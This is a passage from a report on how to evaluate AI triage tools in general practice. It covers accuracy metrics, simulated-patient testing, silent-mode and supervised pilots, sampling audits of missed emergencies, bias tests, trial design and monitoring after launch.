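| Critically ill patients missed | 25 | 100 |
| False alarms | 1,919 | 494 |

The AUC also does not measure calibration. If an update halved every predicted risk, the patients would stay in the same order, so the AUC would not change. But a patient whose estimate fell from 8% to 4% would now be below a 5% threshold.

Ashour and El-Banna could not pool sensitivity and specificity because most of the studies didn't report both at comparable thresholds. They projected that, per 10,000 visits, AI triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. These projections depend on assumptions about thresholds and how common critical illness is.

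In *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026), the best of 16 models reached an AUC of 0.87 at identifying emergencies from a patient's first few answers. At an error margin of 5%, it could classify only about half of users as emergencies or non-emergencies. The rest would have to answer more questions or speak to someone, which can affect how many staff a service with a similar AUC needs.

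Very high performance figures from past records are suspect. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a 2026 review of 14 studies, found AUCs as high as 0.991. It suggests that the 0.991 may come from overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training data, or from leakage, where information about the outcome gets into the inputs. None of the 14 studies was a prospective or randomised trial.

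### Simulated patients and real users

A simulated patient lets developers repeat a conversation many times to check how consistent a tool is. SAFE-Triage ran each of 40 cases 20 times. The prompted model gave its most common level in 85% of runs on average. The version with added rules chose the same level every time, but it was wrong more often.

Running the same cases repeatedly does not replace testing a wider variety of cases. When the researchers tested stroke, heart attack and blood clots in the lung, the prompted model undertriaged three cases and the other version undertriaged one, although the prompted model had done better in the large test. This comparison includes only 12 patients, however many times the researchers ran each case.

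Simulated patients are also unusually easy to interview. The one that answered the prompted model typically replied in 13 words and expressed uncertainty in only 0.8% of its answers. A developer should add simulated patients who ramble, contradict themselves, write in a second language or stop answering. Even then, real people are likely to behave in ways the tests didn't cover. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients' scores only weakly predicted those of human participants.

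Physicians playing patients make mistakes too. In the Swedish study, they entered symptoms that didn't match the written case in 58 of 448 attempts, about one in eight, after the researchers had set aside five cases as too vague. Ilicki and colleagues excluded those attempts, which made sense for testing the checker's rules, but a test of the whole workflow has to include them because a patient who misreads a question still needs the right care.

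Grading the conversations with a language model would save time, but its scores are a weak substitute for a clinician's. In SAFE-Triage, the correlation between GPT-5.2's ratings and those of two clinicians averaged only about 0.19 across the aspects rated. It was higher for some clinical questions, such as whether the diagnosis was accurate, and close to zero for others. Heerschap and colleagues therefore recommend using automatic ratings for screening, not to replace clinical review.

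The next step is to recruit real patients and have a nurse assess each of them immediately, whatever the software advises. The practice should include older people, people with limited English and people who use only a phone. The nurse can then ask the patients what they thought each question meant, which would probably expose a flaw like the one in the form's chest pain question before it put anyone at risk.

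### Silent mode and the supervised pilot

In silent mode, the software rates real requests while staff triage them as usual and never see the ratings. The practice learns how the software handles requests from its own patients, including those with blank answers and those that a daughter writes for her father. Because the software doesn't influence staff decisions, those decisions provide the baseline that TriageGO's override records lack. A few weeks of ratings would show how many requests the software would flag, and therefore how many nurses the practice would need.

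Only scoring and routing can run silently. New intake questions change what patients tell the practice as soon as the patients see them.

The practice must also decide in advance what to do if the hidden rating is "emergency" but staff have booked the patient for next week. Ignoring the rating would avoid influencing the results but would be hard to defend afterwards. A clinician outside the triage team could receive these cases at once and call any patient who seems to be in danger. The researchers should record each call, because it changes the outcome they are trying to measure.

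In a supervised pilot, staff then see the ratings, but nothing takes effect until a nurse approves it. The pilot gives the first direct evidence of how many of the software's misses staff catch and how many correct ratings they wrongly lower, the two rates that determine whether overrides help. Response times will probably look better than they would in normal use, because staff know that researchers are watching and may have extra colleagues on duty. To test staff attention more realistically, the practice could add requests from invented patients with deliberately wrong ratings, some shortly before closing. It should keep these few enough that they don't delay real patients.

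### The emergencies that nobody overrode

Overrides are easy to audit because the software already lists them, but auditing only overrides undercounts missed emergencies. In the earlier example of 200 emergencies, the auditor would find the 12 that the software missed but staff caught and the nine that staff wrongly downgraded, but not the eight that both missed. The software would appear to have missed 12 emergencies instead of 20, and the service as a whole would appear to have missed nine instead of 17.

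This is called verification bias, and it gets worse as staff become less watchful. If they had rescued only four of the 20, the auditor would have found only four software errors, and the software would have looked safer because staff were correcting it less often.

Random sampling fixes this by giving every accepted decision a known chance of review. Suppose the eight missed emergencies are among 9,000 requests that both software and staff treated as non-urgent. If the practice checks 900 of these at random, each missed emergency it finds counts as ten in the estimated total. The estimate is right on average, but 43% of samples this size would contain none of the eight.

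The practice can find more missed emergencies with the same 900 checks by sampling risky requests more heavily. It might check half of the 1,000 requests that mention the chest, breathing or a sudden headache, or that leave an essential question blank, and 5% of the other 8,000. If six of the eight missed emergencies are in the riskier group, the practice would expect to find three of them, and only about 1% of samples would contain no missed emergencies. To keep the estimate unbiased, it must count each emergency from the riskier group twice and each one from the rest 20 times.

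A reviewer should phone the patient or check hospital, ambulance and death records rather than only reread the request, because the patient may not have mentioned the symptom that mattered. If the practice can link those records to every request, it should also review all patients who died or went to hospital within a week. This finds many of the worst misses without sampling, but it doesn't find patients who stayed at home with, for example, a small heart attack.

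### How many emergencies a study needs

Undertriage of emergencies can only be measured on emergencies, however many requests a practice receives. If a study includes 200 and the service undertriages 20 of them, the rate is 10%. The usual approximation for the 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of emergencies. Here that gives 10% plus or minus 4.2 percentage points, or roughly 6% to 14%. The upper end is more than twice the lower, so the study could not tell a fairly good service from a poor one.

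If one request in 500 is an emergency, the Leeds practice would need 100,000 requests, or about 250 working days, to collect those 200. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many emergencies, or four years at one practice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in undertriage from 10% to 5%, a comparison needs about 430 emergencies in each group. The four primary care studies that Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues found were far too small for this, even when pooled.

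### Testing for differences between patients

In SAFE-Triage, the prompted model undertriaged 26.3% of patients with sudden neurological complaints, such as slurred speech or weakness on one side. This was twice its overall rate.

Measuring undertriage separately for each group requires enough emergencies in each. If 20 of the 200 emergencies involve patients with limited English and the service undertriages two of them, the rate is again 10%. The approximation above is unreliable with so few patients, but an exact method gives an interval of about 1% to 32%. Finding "no significant difference" in such a small sample is almost no evidence that the service is equally safe for these patients.

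Changing one detail in an otherwise identical record is a more sensitive test. Philip Jarrett and colleagues published a large test of this kind in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how they used emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess to pair patients who had seemed similarly ill on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. The researchers asked three open-source language models which patient should go first, then added details such as a psychiatric history and checked whether the choice changed.

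Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports results from 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient who later deteriorated as a frequent visitor turned the model's choice against that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. These are the worst results, and the effect varied widely between models, but the frequent-visitor label did some harm in every model and in both sets of records.

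Stigmatising wording did more damage than neutral wording, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. However, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of wording, because the paired phrases can describe different medical situations. In one pair, the neutral phrase was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and the stigmatising phrase was "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". That medical difference is still a poor reason for a model to make someone wait, since injecting drugs raises the risk of serious infection.

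Adding race, language or insurance status to the record did not consistently shift the models' choices in a harmful way. This is reassuring about those labels, but it doesn't show that the models serve all groups equally well. A patient with limited English may describe chest pressure differently or skip a question, and changing a label in a finished record can't reproduce that. The models also chose between only two patients at a time, whereas a nurse has to rank everyone in the waiting room.

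The Leeds practice could run a small version before launch. It would take 200 old requests from patients who turned out to be seriously ill, add "frequent attender" or "anxiety" to each, and count how often the rating falls. It should also rerun the unchanged requests, because some language models give different answers to the same input. Then it should compare real outcomes by age, language, disability and mental health history, pooling data with other practices to have enough emergencies to compare.

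### A trial of intake, integration and override

The PreA trial could not separate the chatbot's effect from that of the specialist who saw every patient. To separate them, a trial needs pairs of groups that differ in only one component. Every group below except the current-practice group would use the same software to rate urgency.

| Group | Intake | Where the software's rating goes | Nurse review before it takes effect |
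|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | Fixed form | No software rating | Nurse decides |
| Form with override | Fixed form | Practice's queue and appointments | Yes |
| AI with override | AI conversation | Practice's queue and appointments | Yes |
| AI without review | AI conversation | Practice's queue and appointments | No |
| AI alone | AI conversation | Only to the patient, who must contact the practice | No |

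Three comparisons then answer the separate questions:

- "AI with override" against "form with override" shows the effect of AI intake.
- "AI without review" against "AI alone" shows the effect of integration.
- "AI with override" against "AI without review" shows the effect of human override.

A trial comparing "AI with override" to current practice would show a buyer whether the whole package is an improvement. Testing whether override matters as much with a fixed intake form would require another group.

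Each practice should switch between arrangements by the week, in random order, as practices did in the German DASI trial. If researchers randomised individual patients instead, the same nurses would handle all the groups at once and might apply what they learned from one group to another. Reviewing some patients sooner would also delay the rest. With weekly switching, the result for each arrangement includes its effect on the queue.

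The main outcome would be the share of emergencies that received appropriate care within a time limit, as judged by the panel. Researchers would follow everyone from the first message, including people who gave up or went elsewhere. Otherwise "AI alone" would look safest if its sickest patients never contacted the practice. Harm, overrides, response time and workload would be secondary outcomes.

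Withholding review from some patients is the hardest part to justify. Every group should keep the fixed emergency questions, and anyone who reports a danger sign should reach a nurse immediately. In the two groups without review, a separate safety nurse could read the remaining requests within an hour and call patients who are in danger. The trial would count each of these calls as a serious miss. The nurse's check protects patients, but the trial would then compare prompt review with a delayed check, so it would underestimate the harm of having no review.

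Five groups with 430 emergencies each need 2,150 in total, which would take about 1.1 million requests. Eleven practices the size of the one in Leeds could supply that many in a year. The number of requests needed would be higher, because patients who report a danger sign get the same care in every group and so add little to the comparison. But general practices in England receive 1.1 million online requests in about four days, so there are enough patients. The obstacle is organising the practices and linking their records.

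### Monitoring after launch

Missed emergencies are too rare to serve as the practice's only alarm. Suppose the service misses 17 a year, or about 1.4 a month. An alarm set at three misses in a month would go off by chance in about one month in six. If the true rate doubled, the alarm would still not go off in nearly half of months. These figures assume the practice discovers every miss, which it won't.

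The practice should therefore also watch measures that change faster, such as requests past their deadline, unanswered alerts, essential questions left blank, and separate counts of upgrades and downgrades. A sudden fall in upgrades could mean that the software has improved or that nurses have stopped checking it. Reviewing a random sample of accepted decisions can show which, so the sampling has to continue for as long as the system runs.

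Any change to the model, its instructions, the form or the thresholds can make earlier results out of date. Before letting a new version book any appointments, the practice should run it on the collection of past emergencies, then in silent mode beside the old version.
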